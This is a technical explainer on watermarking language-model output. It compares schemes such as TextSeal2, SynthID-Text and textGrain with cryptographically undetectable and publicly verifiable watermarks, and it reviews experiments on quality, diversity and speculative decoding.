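They also found a small distortion in the original TextSeal implementation. Its random numbers had only 8,191 possible values, so the rule selected rare tokens slightly less often than it should have. TextSeal2 uses random numbers with many more possible values, and its output passed their tests for distortion.

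### Measured diversity and detection

Sander and colleagues compared these schemes on Qwen3.5-9B at temperature 1. They measured Self-BLEU on 32 answers to each of 100 questions under a fixed key, and detection on 100-token answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The last column shows results when predictable tokens count less toward the score.

| Scheme | Self-BLEU | Detected | Detected, weighted by entropy |
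|---|---|---|---|
| TextSeal, fair coin | 20.6 | 42% | 59% |
| SynthID-Text, 10 rounds | 20.9 | 54% | 72% |
| textGrain, β = 0.5 | 20.9 | 65% | 74% |
| TextSeal2, ρ = 0.9 | 20.7 | 63% | 78% |

TextSeal comes last at nearly equal diversity. The original TextSeal paper found that TextSeal beat SynthID-Text at every level of diversity, but that comparison used a larger model, a temperature of 0.8 and 400-token answers.

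TextSeal2 and textGrain are about equally good. When their answers were equally diverse, TextSeal2 detected 11 percentage points more answers than textGrain on Llama-3.1-8B, but 5 points fewer on Qwen3.5-27B. When Sander and colleagues measured diversity by counting distinct four-token sequences instead of using Self-BLEU, textGrain moved slightly ahead on Qwen3.5-9B, detecting 66% of answers to TextSeal2's 62%.

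At a temperature of 0.7, TextSeal2 and textGrain each detected only 22% of 100-token answers, and the original TextSeal detected 9%. Lower temperatures leave less entropy to split between diversity and detection.

No independent comparison settles which of the newest schemes is best. Meta and Mistral have each found their own scheme to be at least as good as the alternatives. OpenAI had not released textGrain's code when Meta ran its tests, so textGrain's deployed settings may differ from the ones Meta tested.

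The loss of diversity can be small in absolute terms. On competition mathematics problems, 16 unmarked answers to the same problem had an average Self-BLEU of 44.8, compared with 45.6 to 46.8 for watermarked answers. These low-entropy answers were already very similar, and the watermarks in them were hard to detect.

### The conflict with speculative decoding

Speculative decoding creates another problem for key-derived random numbers. Suppose the small model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6, "grey" 0.3 and "gloomy" 0.1, while the large model gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The small model drafts a word at random from its own probabilities. The software always accepts the draft if the large model gives that word at least as high a probability. Otherwise it accepts with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the small model's, which is one third for "overcast".

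This accepts 60% of drafted words. After a rejection, the software draws a replacement from the words that the small model gave a lower probability than the large model did. Here, it draws "grey" with a probability of 0.25 and "gloomy" with 0.75. The resulting word follows the large model's distribution exactly.

Now suppose both models use Aaronson's rule with the same key. Each model's choice is fully determined, and the software can accept the draft only if the two choices agree. In this example, it accepts the draft 55% of the time instead of 60%. Zhengmian Hu and Heng Huang showed in 2024 that such a loss is hard to avoid. A watermark shifts the two models' distributions in different directions under different keys, and the average difference between them can't be smaller than the difference between the original distributions. The average is usually larger, so the software rejects more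 drafts and the model runs more slowly.

The software can keep the full acceptance rate by comparing the original probabilities, but then it needs new random numbers for the replacements, because reusing the draft's numbers would distort the output. If the draft word was "overcast", "grey" probably had a poor number, since it had a fair chance of being selected but wasn't. The rule would therefore select "gloomy" for 86% of replacements instead of 75%.

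TextSeal draws replacements with its other key, which preserves the distribution but splits the signal between two keys. In Sander and colleagues' tests with eight drafts at a time, the last token of each round made up 37% of the text. When a scheme drew most of these last tokens with a second key, they scored only 0.84 on average under the first key, below the 1.0 expected from unmarked text. The replacements scored low because they were tokens that the earlier draw had not chosen, and their low scores weakened the evidence from the other tokens.

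TextSeal2 solves this by using the losing tokens' remaining waiting times, which after the draft are fresh random numbers that depend on the key. The software runs one more race on them to decide both how many drafts to keep and which token comes next. Kept drafts scored 1.42 on average and the last tokens 1.34, so almost the whole text carries the watermark under the same keys. Sander and colleagues prove that this method preserves the large model's distribution and accepts as many drafts as decoding without a watermark.

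The table shows their results for 200-token answers at equal diversity and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Scheme | Detected without speculative decoding | Detected with it | Tokens per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% | unchanged |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% | unchanged |
| textGrain with a second key | 89% | 67% | unchanged |
| textGrain, OpenAI's method | – | 84% | 5% fewer |
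| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% | unchanged |

OpenAI's method compares the marked distributions of the two models, which keeps most of the signal but accepts fewer drafts, as Hu and Huang's result predicts. This slows the model down but doesn't make the text worse. Mistral says that Keyrings also works with speculative decoding and serves responses nearly as fast as an unmarked model.

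## Can a watermark be impossible to notice without the key?

When the key is fixed, a user who doesn't have it can detect a SynthID-Text watermark by comparing repeated answers to the same prompt. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) describes a watermark that users can't detect this way, however many times they repeat the prompt.

They define undetectability with a game. An observer gets access to two models. The first is the original, and a coin toss decides whether the second is the original again or a version watermarked with a randomly chosen key. The observer may send any prompts to either model, repeat them, and choose each new prompt based on earlier answers. The observer must then guess whether the second model has a watermark.

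A blind guess is right half the time. The watermark is undetectable if no efficient observer can beat that by more than a negligible amount. The definitions of "efficient" and "negligible" both depend on a security parameter, λ (lambda), which is often the length of the key in bits. An efficient observer's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of λ, such as λ³. A negligible amount shrinks faster than one divided by any such power, as 2^(−λ) does. Doubling λ from 64 to 128 would give an observer whose running time is λ³ eight times as long to work, but would divide an advantage of 2^(−λ) over guessing by about 18 billion billion.

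### From undetectability to quality

Suppose a program scores answers from 0 to 1, and the watermark lowers the average score by 0.02. An observer could run the program on 20,000 answers from the watermarked model and 20,000 from the original. Chance differences between the two averages have a standard deviation of at most 0.005, so the observer would see a gap of about four standard deviations and nearly always identify the watermarked model. The watermark would therefore be detectable. Christ and Gunn (2024) point out in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* that the same argument applies to any quality measure that a computer can calculate in reasonable time.

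This guarantee covers diversity, because the program can score a batch of answers together, as Self-BLEU does. It also rules out watermarks that preserve quality only on average over keys. The key stays the same for the whole game, and the observer can compare the two models question by question, so better answers to some questions can't offset worse answers to others.

If human readers reliably preferred unmarked answers, an observer without the key could use their ratings to detect the watermark. The guarantee therefore extends to people if we assume only that they can't sense a pattern that no feasible computation could find.

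Christ and Gunn acknowledge that a watermark may not need to be undetectable, since users might accept a noticeable change that leaves the text just as good. They still defend undetectability because nobody can measure quality in every use of a language model. Publishing the key would make the watermark detectable, but Christ and colleagues note that the text would keep its quality, as long as the definition of quality doesn't depend on the key.

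### Using the start of a response as a seed

Each response needs its own random numbers to avoid key collisions, and the detector has to be able to reconstruct them. A serial number for each response would work if the detector had it, but writing the number into the text would change the text. Christ and colleagues instead use the opening of the response as its serial number.

Their software represents each token as a string of bits, so that each choice is either 0 or 1. GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens needs 17 bits per token. The software then generates a response as follows.

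1. The software draws the first bits with ordinary random numbers. After each one it adds −log₂ *p* to a running total, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the bit that came up.
2. When the total reaches λ, the software stores the text so far as the seed.
3. For each later bit, a pseudorandom function turns the key, the seed and the bit's position into a number *u* between 0 and 1. Without the key, nobody can feasibly tell these numbers from random ones.
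4. The software writes a 1 if *u* is no greater than the model's probability of a 1, and a 0 otherwise.

The running total is the text's empirical entropy. It measures how surprising the model's actual choices were, whereas ordinary entropy is an average over everything the model might have written. "Overcast", with a probability of 0.6, adds 0.74 bits, and "grey", with 0.4, adds 1.32. At about 1.4 bits per token, a 128-bit seed takes up about the first 90 tokens, which carry no watermark.

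Two responses get the same random numbers only if they have the same seed. The chance that a new response has the same seed as a given earlier one is at most 2^(−λ). With λ = 128, the chance of any repeated seed among a trillion responses is less than one in 600 trillion.

The detector has the key but not the position where the seed ends, so it tries every possible position. For each one, it recomputes the values of *u* and adds −ln *u* for every 1 in the text and −ln(1 − *u*) for every 0. As in Aaronson's detector, an unmarked bit scores 1 on average. A marked bit with entropy *h* scores 1 + 0.69*h*, so the total is unusually high when the detector tries the right seed.

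A second version of the scheme can also detect the watermark in excerpts. Whenever the text has accumulated enough new entropy, the software replaces the seed with the latest stretch of text, so an excerpt is long enough if it contains two complete stretches.

### What happens to predictable text

Christ and colleagues prove that the detector will almost certainly find the watermark if the response's empirical entropy is at least

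(4 / ln 2) λ√*L*

where *L* is the length of the response in bits. Less surprising responses may escape detection, but they don't get worse. The watermark remains undetectable for any model and any prompt, and false positives remain negligible.

No undetectable scheme can reliably mark highly predictable responses. If a response has *t* bits of empirical entropy, the unmarked model produces it with probability 2^(−*t*). An observer can repeat the prompt a small multiple of 2^*t* times and measure how often the response appears. A hundred repetitions would be enough for the list of primes that a model gives 95% of the time, and a few million would be enough for a response with 20 bits. Marking such responses would change how often they appear, and the observer would notice.

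A high average entropy doesn't solve this problem. A model could return an empty response 99% of the time and a very long string of random bits the rest of the time. Lengthening the string can raise the average entropy without limit, but an undetectable watermark could still mark only about 1% of the responses. This is why the condition depends on how surprising the particular response is.

### The difference that remains

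No detectable watermark, including this one, can exactly preserve the distribution of repeated answers under one key. Christ and colleagues show how an observer with unlimited computing power could tell whether a model is watermarked. The observer would collect answers from that model and from the original, then run the detector on both sets with every possible key. If the model is watermarked, the correct key would flag many more of its answers than of the original's.

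A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer that tested a billion billion keys per second would take about 11 trillion years to try them all. An observer who could win faster would have to distinguish the pseudorandom function's output from random numbers, because the proof shows how to turn any efficient winning observer into a method for doing so. Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist.

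The distributions of marked and unmarked output therefore differ, but detecting the difference without the key, even with a quality score, would require breaking a cryptographic assumption.

### How much text and computation it takes

The condition for guaranteed detection requires responses far too long for a chatbot. With λ = 128, 1.4 bits of entropy per token and 17 bits to encode each token, a response would need about 4.7 million tokens. Most of that length comes from using λ for both the seed and the detection threshold to simplify the proof, which puts the threshold 128 standard deviations above the average. With a 128-bit seed and a threshold of six standard deviations, the detector would catch half of the responses at roughly 750 tokens, and false positives would still be very rare.

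That is still long for a chatbot's answer. Most of the 17 bits in a token are nearly certain once the model has chosen the first few, and these nearly certain bits add noise to the score. Christ and colleagues suggest a Huffman code, which represents common tokens with fewer bits.

Detection is also slow, because the time needed grows with the square of the length of the text. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) implemented the scheme without much optimisation for Mistral 7B, a small open model. Detection took between 10 and 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours). Generation slowed too, almost entirely because the software had to convert tokens into bits.

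The watermark is also fragile. If an editor changes one word in the seed, the detector computes different numbers for everything after it. In the version for excerpts, detection requires at least one seed and the marked stretch after it to remain intact.

### Pseudorandom codes

Christ and Gunn set out to make an undetectable watermark that tolerates edits. They observe that in schemes based on hashing the preceding text, hashing a long stretch makes the watermark fragile, while hashing a short one makes collisions frequent enough for an observer to notice.

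One solution is a pseudorandom error-correcting code. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a recipient can recover it after some bits have changed, but this redundancy creates a visible pattern. In a pseudorandom code, the encoded strings, called codewords, look like random bits to anyone without the key. The message can be just "1", meaning that a watermark is present. The software generates a new codeword for each response or section of a response.

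The codeword then replaces the random numbers used to choose the text. Suppose a 1 stands for "overcast", which has a probability of 0.6, and a 0 stands for "grey". If the codeword's bit is 1, the software always writes "overcast". If it is 0, the software writes "grey" 80% of the time and "overcast" 20%. Codeword bits look like fair coin tosses, so "overcast" still appears 60% of the time, and the word matches the codeword 90% of the time. If "overcast" had a probability of 0.99, the match rate would be only 51%.

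*New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (2024) describes the model as a noisy channel that takes in a codeword and returns a damaged copy of it as text. The detector tests whether the text's bits are close to a codeword, which doesn't require the model or the prompt.

#### Hidden parity checks

In Christ and Gunn's main construction, the key is a list of parity checks. Each check names a few positions in the codeword, say the 3rd, 8th and 11th, whose bits should contain an even number of 1s. The software adds a little random noise to each codeword, so a few checks fail even before the model damages it. In unrelated text about half of the checks hold, and in marked text more of them do. If a share *e* of the bits is wrong at random, a check on *t* positions holds with probability

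1/2 + (1 − 2*e*)^*t* / 2

| Positions per check | Checks that hold, 10% of bits wrong | Checks that hold, 40% of bits wrong | Possible checks in 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.6% | 50.4% | 166 million |
| 10 | 55.4% | 50.0% | 2.6 × 10²³ |

A check that covers few positions gives a strong signal, but an observer can find it by trying every combination of positions. Covering more positions makes the check harder to find but greatly weakens the signal. Christ and Gunn let the number of positions per check grow in proportion to the logarithm of the codeword's length.

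The proof of undetectability assumes that learning parity with noise is hard. This means that if someone adds up randomly chosen sets of secret bits and corrupts some of the results, nobody can efficiently tell those results from random bits. One version of the proof assumes that the problem is hard even for algorithms that run for a very long time. The other assumes only that it is hard for efficient algorithms, but also assumes that nobody can efficiently detect a short parity check hidden in otherwise random data (the planted XOR assumption).

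A watermark's undetectability is only as reliable as the assumption behind it. Christ and Gunn don't consider planted XOR a standard assumption, and the first version of their paper used it with parameters for which it is false. An anonymous reviewer noticed the error, and they changed the parameters without losing any results.

In theory, these codes let the watermark survive random substitutions and, if the text has few repeated words, random deletions. These results require sufficiently long texts with enough entropy. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) points out that, without further assumptions about the text, earlier robust schemes need many tokens whose entropy is proportional to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The paper's own scheme needs only a fixed share of tokens with one bit of entropy each, but it too is theoretical and has not been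 tested at any text length.

#### The lengths needed in practice

Real text is a very noisy channel for a watermark. Liu and Sakzad (2026), in *Concrete Cryptanalysis of the Permuted Reed–Solomon Pseudorandom Code for LLM Watermarking*, measured how often the text's bits would differ from the codeword's. For 65% of the bits in Llama-2-7B's text, the rate was at least 49%, so those bits carried almost no information about the codeword. For the older and less capable GPT-2, the share was 36%. More capable models often assign a higher probability to the most likely next word, which makes their text a noisier channel.

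Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* that the parity-check code would need codewords much longer than any model's output to be fully secure. They also found that real text had too little entropy for the original detector to work.

Liu and Sakzad studied a newer code built from polynomials, in which a secret key scrambles the positions and symbols. They devised a test to detect the watermark without the key by comparing pairs of responses. With 300-word responses, the test would need between about 500 million and 300 quadrillion responses, depending on the model and how much extra noise the code must tolerate. Raising the required number of responses to 2¹²⁸, a common security standard, would take responses of 1,000 to 1,600 words from GPT-2 and 3,500 to 4,400 words from Llama-2-7B.

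A provider concerned only with quality would need much less than 2¹²⁸. If no test could find the watermark with fewer than 500 million responses, the watermark could change the average of a score between 0 and 1 by at most about 0.0001. The stricter standard matters more against people who want to find the watermark to remove or forge it. But Liu and Sakzad analysed only one test, and a better one might need fewer responses.

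*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) presents a practical scheme, tested on two language models, and a separate scheme that is provably undetectable but remains theoretical.

### Letting anyone check the watermark

All of these detectors need the secret key, so the provider usually runs the test. Fairoze and colleagues argue that this may be unacceptable because someone who wants to check a medical summary may not want to send it to an AI company, and a company accused in court of generating a harmful text shouldn't be the one to test it. Publishing the key would let anyone run the detector, but also let anyone put the watermark on text the model didn't write.

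Digital signatures avoid this problem by using two keys. The provider signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a public one. Fairoze and colleagues hide a signature in the text.

1. The model writes a short opening block in the normal way.
2. The software computes a hash of the block and signs it with the private key. It adds some error correction and scrambles the result so that it looks random.
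3. For each bit of the result, the model drafts another short block. If the block's hash gives the wrong bit, the software discards it and the model tries again, on average twice per bit.

The detector recovers the bits by hashing the blocks, then uses the public key to check that the signature matches the opening. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new opening.

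Redrafting works only if both hash values are possible. After "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", the next word is almost certainly "Rex". If "Rex" gives the wrong bit, further drafts won't help. The software then accepts the wrong bit and relies on error correction, which in the tests could repair two such errors per signature.

The text must also have enough entropy for the watermark to preserve its quality. The hash divides all possible versions of a block into two groups, and the scheme picks each group half the time. This leaves the probabilities unchanged only if the model would also have picked each group half the time. If no version has a probability above 2^(−20), the proof shows that each group's share is within about 0.2 percentage points of half in nearly every case. If the limit is 2^(−5), the share may be anywhere between about 30% and 70%.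 *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) contrasts this with the scheme by Christ and colleagues, which is undetectable regardless of entropy. Predictable text only weakens detection in that scheme, whereas this one can also distort the output.

Fairoze and colleagues tested blocks of 16 and 32 characters. A signature of 328 bits, or 360 with error correction, took up about 1,000 tokens with 16-character blocks and 2,000 with 32-character blocks. Sixteen characters are only about four tokens, so many blocks probably had too little entropy for the proof to guarantee much. GPT-4 Turbo rated 250 texts from each version on a scale of 0 to 100, and the averages ranged from 27 to 40, with no significant difference between marked and unmarked text. The scores varied so widely that the results rule out only a large loss of quality.

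Detection took about 0.01 seconds because the detector knew where the signature began. An excerpt is guaranteed to be detectable only if it contains an unbroken stretch of about 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, twice the combined length of a signature and its opening. A single edit can spoil the rest of a signature because each block's hash depends on the blocks before it.

Some newer proposals try to avoid this fragility. *DHMark* (2026) notes that signature schemes often have to recover a long string reliably. It instead bases its public test on Diffie–Hellman, a method for agreeing on a shared secret over a public channel. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) combines pseudorandom codes with signatures designed to tolerate changes, but still needs long, high-entropy blocks. According to *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), robust, unforgeable watermarks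 that anyone can check are possible in principle, but won't be practical until text can carry embedded data more reliably.

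## What have experiments and deployed products shown about quality?

The watermarks in Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT have a weaker guarantee than the cryptographic schemes. These watermarks preserve the model's probabilities only on average over keys, and only if the software matches the assumptions in the proofs. A coding error or an unlucky key could make the output worse, so companies and outside researchers have also compared watermarked and unwatermarked text directly.

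### Google's live test

Before Google adopted the SynthID-Text watermark, it sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues analysed about 20 million responses, which users could rate with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Thumbs-up made up 0.01% more of the ratings for the watermarked model, and thumbs-down 0.02% less. (These differences should be equal because the two shares add up to 100%, but rounding may explain the mismatch.) Both differences slightly favoured the watermark, but neither was statistically significant.

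The precision of the result depends on how many people pressed a button, which was probably a small part of the 20 million. The article gives neither the number of ratings nor the width of the confidence intervals, so one can only estimate how large a loss could have gone unnoticed. With *n* ratings for each version and a thumbs-up share of *s*, chance alone keeps the difference between the versions within

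1.96 √(2*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

in 95% of cases. The table assumes that *s* is one half, which gives the widest margin.

| Share of responses that users rated | Ratings per version | Loss that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1.4 percentage points |
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.4 percentage points |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 0.1 percentage points |

In the middle case, the watermark could have turned about one in 230 rated answers from good to bad without producing a statistically significant difference. Few users would care about a loss that small, but it would fail Gruber's standard.

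Because Google assigned the queries at random, the two groups of responses should have differed only in the watermark. But each rating concerned a single response, so the test did not measure diversity across responses. People also rate only what they notice, so a fluent answer with a wrong date may well get a thumbs-up.

Google also ran a smaller test and published its data. Raters compared marked and unmarked answers by Gemma 7B side by side, for 3,000 questions that called for an explanation of several sentences. They judged grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality. Dathathri and colleagues found no significant difference on any of the five, whether or not they counted ties.

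If raters had no real preference and there were no ties, the share who chose the watermarked answer would fall within 1.8 percentage points of 50% in 95% of cases. If the watermark spoiled a fraction *q* of the answers and raters always noticed, that share would drop by *q*/2. The watermark could therefore have spoiled one answer in 28 without a significant result, or somewhat fewer if many comparisons ended in ties. This test was probably less precise than the live one, but its raters could compare both answers.

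The questions also suited the watermark, because an explanation for a general reader can be worded in many ways and contains few exact facts to get wrong. Ye and colleagues used factual questions, which were a harder test. A SynthID-style watermark lost 2.7 points on those questions, though chance alone can produce a gap of that size in a sample of 1,000 pairs.

### Tests by Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI

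Meta tested TextSeal, its two-key version of Aaronson's scheme, with human raters and on benchmarks. In 6,000 comparisons across five languages, Sander and colleagues found no perceptible difference in quality between marked and unmarked answers. By the same calculation as for Google's raters, a watermark that spoiled one answer in 40 could have escaped notice. If each language had 1,200 comparisons, a watermark that spoiled about one answer in 18 in a single language could also have escaped notice.

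In the benchmark tests, Qwen3.5-27B answered 12 sets of difficult problems at a temperature of 0.6. Its accuracy was about the same with and without the watermark. Problems with a single right answer usefully complement human ratings, because a wrong answer counts against the model however well it reads.

In most of these tests, the software also marked contexts that had already occurred in the same response. Sander and colleagues did not have it skip these repeats because they expected three-token contexts to repeat rarely. But their later measurements found many repeats when a model writes out its reasoning, so the benchmark answers probably contained marked repeats too. For answers that did, the guarantee covers single tokens but not the whole response. Accuracy still held up, which suggests that loops and similar side effects were not common enough to ruin many answers.

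Using a fixed watermark key can make benchmark scores less reliable. If a model solves each of 30 exam problems 70% of the time, its score on one attempt has a standard deviation of 8.4 points. Researchers usually reduce this noise by repeating the exam, and averaging 16 independent attempts lowers the standard deviation to 2.1 points. But under Aaronson's rule with one key, all 16 attempts produce the same answers, so it stays at 8.4 points. A distortion-free watermark can then appear to raise or lower the score by several points by chance.

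Such luck might explain some of the odd results for deterministic schemes. It is a weaker explanation for SynthID-Text's large drop on the AIME problems, because that scheme keeps some randomness in each choice, so repeated attempts soon diverge. A fault in the setup seems at least as likely an explanation for that drop.

Anthropic found no effect on Claude's text in internal tests, but it doesn't describe the tests or give figures, so outsiders can't judge how small a loss they would have detected. Its other evidence is Google's two tests, which used Google's models. Anthropic still tells users on its help page, without qualification, that the watermark "doesn't change the meaning, quality, or readability" of a response.

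Some of Anthropic's claims follow from the watermark's design and need no experiment. The company says the watermark won't make Claude write "nubilous", an obscure synonym for "overcast". A distortion-free watermark would produce that word exactly as often as the unmarked model does, averaged over keys. Anthropic also says it doesn't apply the watermark where a different term would break code. In the published version of SynthID-Text, the tournament still runs in such places, but it has no effect when every candidate is the same token.

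OpenAI says that textGrain "matched or exceeded the performance of other approaches we tested", including SynthID-Text. Rijo notes that OpenAI's documents give no figures for these comparisons. In theory, textGrain should not lower average scores, because it is distortion-free. OpenAI plans to add details to its technical report and release the technology as open source, so outside researchers should be able to check its claim.

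### The UWBench comparison

Company tests usually cover one watermark at a time. In UWBench, Wu and colleagues compared many watermarks on summarization and translation, with one response to each of 1,000 prompts. They scored summaries by ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, and by perplexity, where lower is usually better. They scored translations by BLEU and by BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare a translation's meaning with a reference's.

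| Scheme | Summaries: ROUGE-1 | Summaries: perplexity | Translations: BERTScore | Translations: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 0.381 | 6.39 | 0.543 | 20.2 |
| Green list, δ = 0.5 | 0.376 | 6.52 | 0.547 | 20.6 |
| Green list, δ = 1 | 0.375 | 6.85 | 0.535 | 19.9 |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 0.362 | 8.37 | 0.522 | 17.9 |
| Unigram, δ = 2 | 0.357 | 8.28 | 0.519 | 18.5 |
| Permute-and-reweight | 0.375 | 6.49 | 0.539 | 20.6 |
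| SynthID-Text | 0.378 | 6.37 | 0.545 | 20.4 |
| Aaronson's rule (EXP-Edit) | 0.380 | 6.19 | 0.546 | 20.5 |
| Inverse-transform sampling (ITS-Edit) | 0.375 | 6.58 | 0.509 | 18.0 |

The full comparison contains eleven distortion-free configurations. If they all work as designed, differences among their scores are due to chance, so the spread shows how noisy the benchmark is. The ten other than ITS-Edit have BLEU scores between 20.1 and 20.7 (standard deviation 0.19) and an average perplexity of 6.40 (standard deviation 0.10). The unmarked model's scores fall within both ranges, so there is no sign that these ten lose quality on either task.

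The green list with δ = 2 has a perplexity 19 standard deviations above the average of the ten, and its BLEU score is 13 standard deviations below the average. Hu and colleagues measured nearly the same loss in their translation test with a green list of that strength, so distortion is the obvious cause.

With δ = 0.5, however, the green list's scores look like those of a distortion-free scheme, because so weak a bonus changes the text too little for the harm to show up in a test of 1,000 prompts. The weak bonus also makes the watermark hard to detect. Even if every token were a completely free choice, only 62% would be green, and a typical 200-token text would score a *z* of 3.5, below the usual threshold of 4. The losses become visible at about δ = 1, where perplexity is four standard deviations too high.

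Low perplexity does not always mean good text, because repetitive text is also easy to predict. The version of Aaronson's rule has the lowest perplexity in the table, two standard deviations below the average of the ten. That may be chance, but it may also reflect repetition, since Aaronson's rule is prone to loops. The summary's overlap with the reference shows no sign of a problem.

### An outlier among the distortion-free schemes

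ITS-Edit is one of Kuditipudi and colleagues' distortion-free schemes, but its BLEU score is 13 standard deviations below the others and its BERTScore for translations is the lowest in the comparison. Ordinary sampling noise can't account for these scores, so they need a separate explanation. ITS-Edit's summaries look nearly normal.

Reusing a key could lower the translations' overlap with the reference under certain conditions. The scheme uses one shuffled order of the vocabulary and one list of random numbers. Suppose the model opens one translation in ten with a remark such as "Here is the translation". Suppose also that "Here" comes first in the shuffled order and the first random number is 0.05. "Here" then covers the interval from 0 to 0.1, which includes 0.05, so the scheme picks it. If every response starts at the top of the list, every translation opens with the remark and overlaps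 less with the reference. With some other keys, no translation would contain the remark, and the average across keys is still one in ten.

The random starting points in Kuditipudi and colleagues' method guard against this. A few hundred of them would bring the share of such remarks back to roughly one in ten under almost any key. An unlucky key is therefore a good explanation only if the benchmark's software skipped the random start. Otherwise, a programming error is more likely.

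ITS-Edit's ROUGE-1 and BERTScore figures for summaries are identical to those of permute-and-reweight to the fourth decimal. This could be a coincidence, but someone may have copied a value into the wrong row. If the translation test were repeated with twenty different keys, scores that varied widely around 20 would point to key reuse, and scores that stayed near 18 would point to a software fault.

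### Changes in writing style

Benchmarks and ratings might miss a change in how a text reads. In *Signature vs. Substance*, Guo, Smith and Uchendu (2025) looked for such changes in text produced with four watermarks. They had OPT-1.3B continue passages from web pages, then counted parts of speech, measured sentences and used a classifier to label each text's tone. The table shows their results for the green list, Hu and colleagues' distortion-free watermark, and SIR, which uses the meaning of the preceding text to choose which tokens to favour.

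| Average per text | No watermark | Green list | Hu and colleagues' scheme | SIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | 6 | 7 | 13 | 8 |
| Past-tense verbs | 12 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Words per sentence | 24.5 | 19.6 | 21.8 | 24.4 |
| Texts with a negative tone | 47% | 44% | 36% | 68% |
| Edits needed to recover the unmarked text | – | 823 | 375 | 127 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that watermarks preserve meaning but change the unmarked model's style, with Hu and colleagues' scheme and SIR staying closest to it. Distortion is a natural explanation for the green list and SIR, since both change the average probabilities. Hu and colleagues' scheme doesn't change them, so the number of adverbs should stay the same on average over keys, but in this study it doubled.

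Chance is one possible reason. The study has no error margins and no second set of unmarked texts to show how much the counts vary by chance. If the tone figures came from 100 texts per scheme, the drop from 47% to 36% would be only about 1.6 standard deviations. If they came from all roughly 10,000 prompts in the dataset, chance could not plausibly explain the drop.

Decoding settings are another possibility. A distortion-free watermark preserves the probabilities from which the software draws, but this guarantee only helps if the software draws at random. If it always takes the most likely token, the unmarked model in the weather sentence always writes "overcast", which has a probability of 0.6. Permute-and-reweight sampling raises "grey" to 0.8 under half of all keys, and the software takes "grey" under those keys. The share of "grey" rises from zero to one half, although the watermark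 is distortion-free by the definition.

The edit counts are a reason to check this. Guo and colleagues describe them as changes to words, but a text of 1,400 characters has only about 260 words, so a count of 823 must refer to characters. Two texts that a model wrote independently would differ in most of their characters. SIR's texts differ from the unmarked ones by only 127 characters, so they must share most of their wording, either because the texts include the same opening prompt or because the decoding involved very little randomness. If the texts are nearly the same, it is odd that 68% of one set and 47% of the other have a negative tone.

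The safest conclusion is that the study found real differences between particular sets of texts but doesn't show what caused them. The simplest way to check would have been to compare two unmarked sets. If adverbs had doubled there too, the watermark wouldn't be needed to explain the doubling.

Guo and colleagues make a good case for looking beyond perplexity. They cite Singh and Zou (2023), who used a language model as a judge and found that some watermarks made answers less coherent and less thorough, which standard measures had not detected. The flawed reasoning that Rieff and colleagues found behind correct medical answers also supports this case.

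### What an average can hide

A loss of quality on a rare task can barely change an overall rating. Suppose one rated Gemini response in 1,000 concerns drug doses, and a watermark lowers the thumbs-up share for those responses by 14 percentage points. The overall share would fall by 0.014 percentage points, about the size of the differences Google found and attributed to chance.

Looking at the rare task separately doesn't help much. If users rated 1% of the responses, Google would have had about 100 ratings of such answers for each version. With so few ratings, chance alone can produce a difference of up to 14 points. To rule out a two-point loss on that task, Google would have needed about 5,000 ratings per version, from about 500 million responses each.

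Theory can fill part of this gap, because the distortion-free guarantee covers every prompt, however rare the task. The live test then mainly checks the software, and a general fault, such as poor random numbers, would probably affect common tasks too. A green list has no such guarantee, so its average effect on essays is little evidence of its effect on doses.

Safety behaviour is one of the rare cases that matter most. Suppose the first word of a response decides whether a model refuses a dangerous request, and the model complies 1% of the time. By the arithmetic in the "2 + 2 =" example, a green list with δ = 2 would raise that to 2.3% on average. A distortion-free watermark would leave the average at 1%, but if a fixed key determined every choice, the same few requests would succeed every time anyone sent them. Ratings of ordinary answers wouldn't reveal either effect. A rater comparing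 a refusal with a compliant answer might even mark the compliant one as more helpful.

### The dispute over Claude's watermark

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed on its support pages that every Claude model released after August 2 would watermark all of its text, and that users could not turn this off. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) sorts the objections that followed into four claims: the watermark lowers the quality of the output, it secretly carries identifying information, it is useless because anyone can remove it, and it is inescapable because nobody can remove it. The last two contradict each other, and only the first concerns quality.

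John Gruber made that argument most sharply. In the headline of his post, which Keyvan cites, he calls the watermark an "adulteration" of the text and "a perversion of writing". His refusal to give up even an iota of quality is a strong objection to a green list, which trades quality for detection. To apply it to a distortion-free watermark, he would have to show that something was lost, and the tests by Google and Meta found no sign of loss in individual answers. Critics would do better to object to the loss of diversity, because theory guarantees that it exists.

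Some of the critics' unease may not depend on a measurable loss of quality. A writer can object to a tool that serves a purpose other than the writer's own, even if the words are just as good, and experiments on quality can't settle that objection.

Users also can't tell from experience whether watermarking reduces quality. Claude's watermark first arrived together with new models, so any change in the writing could have come from the training instead. Keyvan thinks that AI models' writing has become much worse since the companies began focusing on code, and readers who share that impression may well attribute the decline to the watermark when they hear of it.

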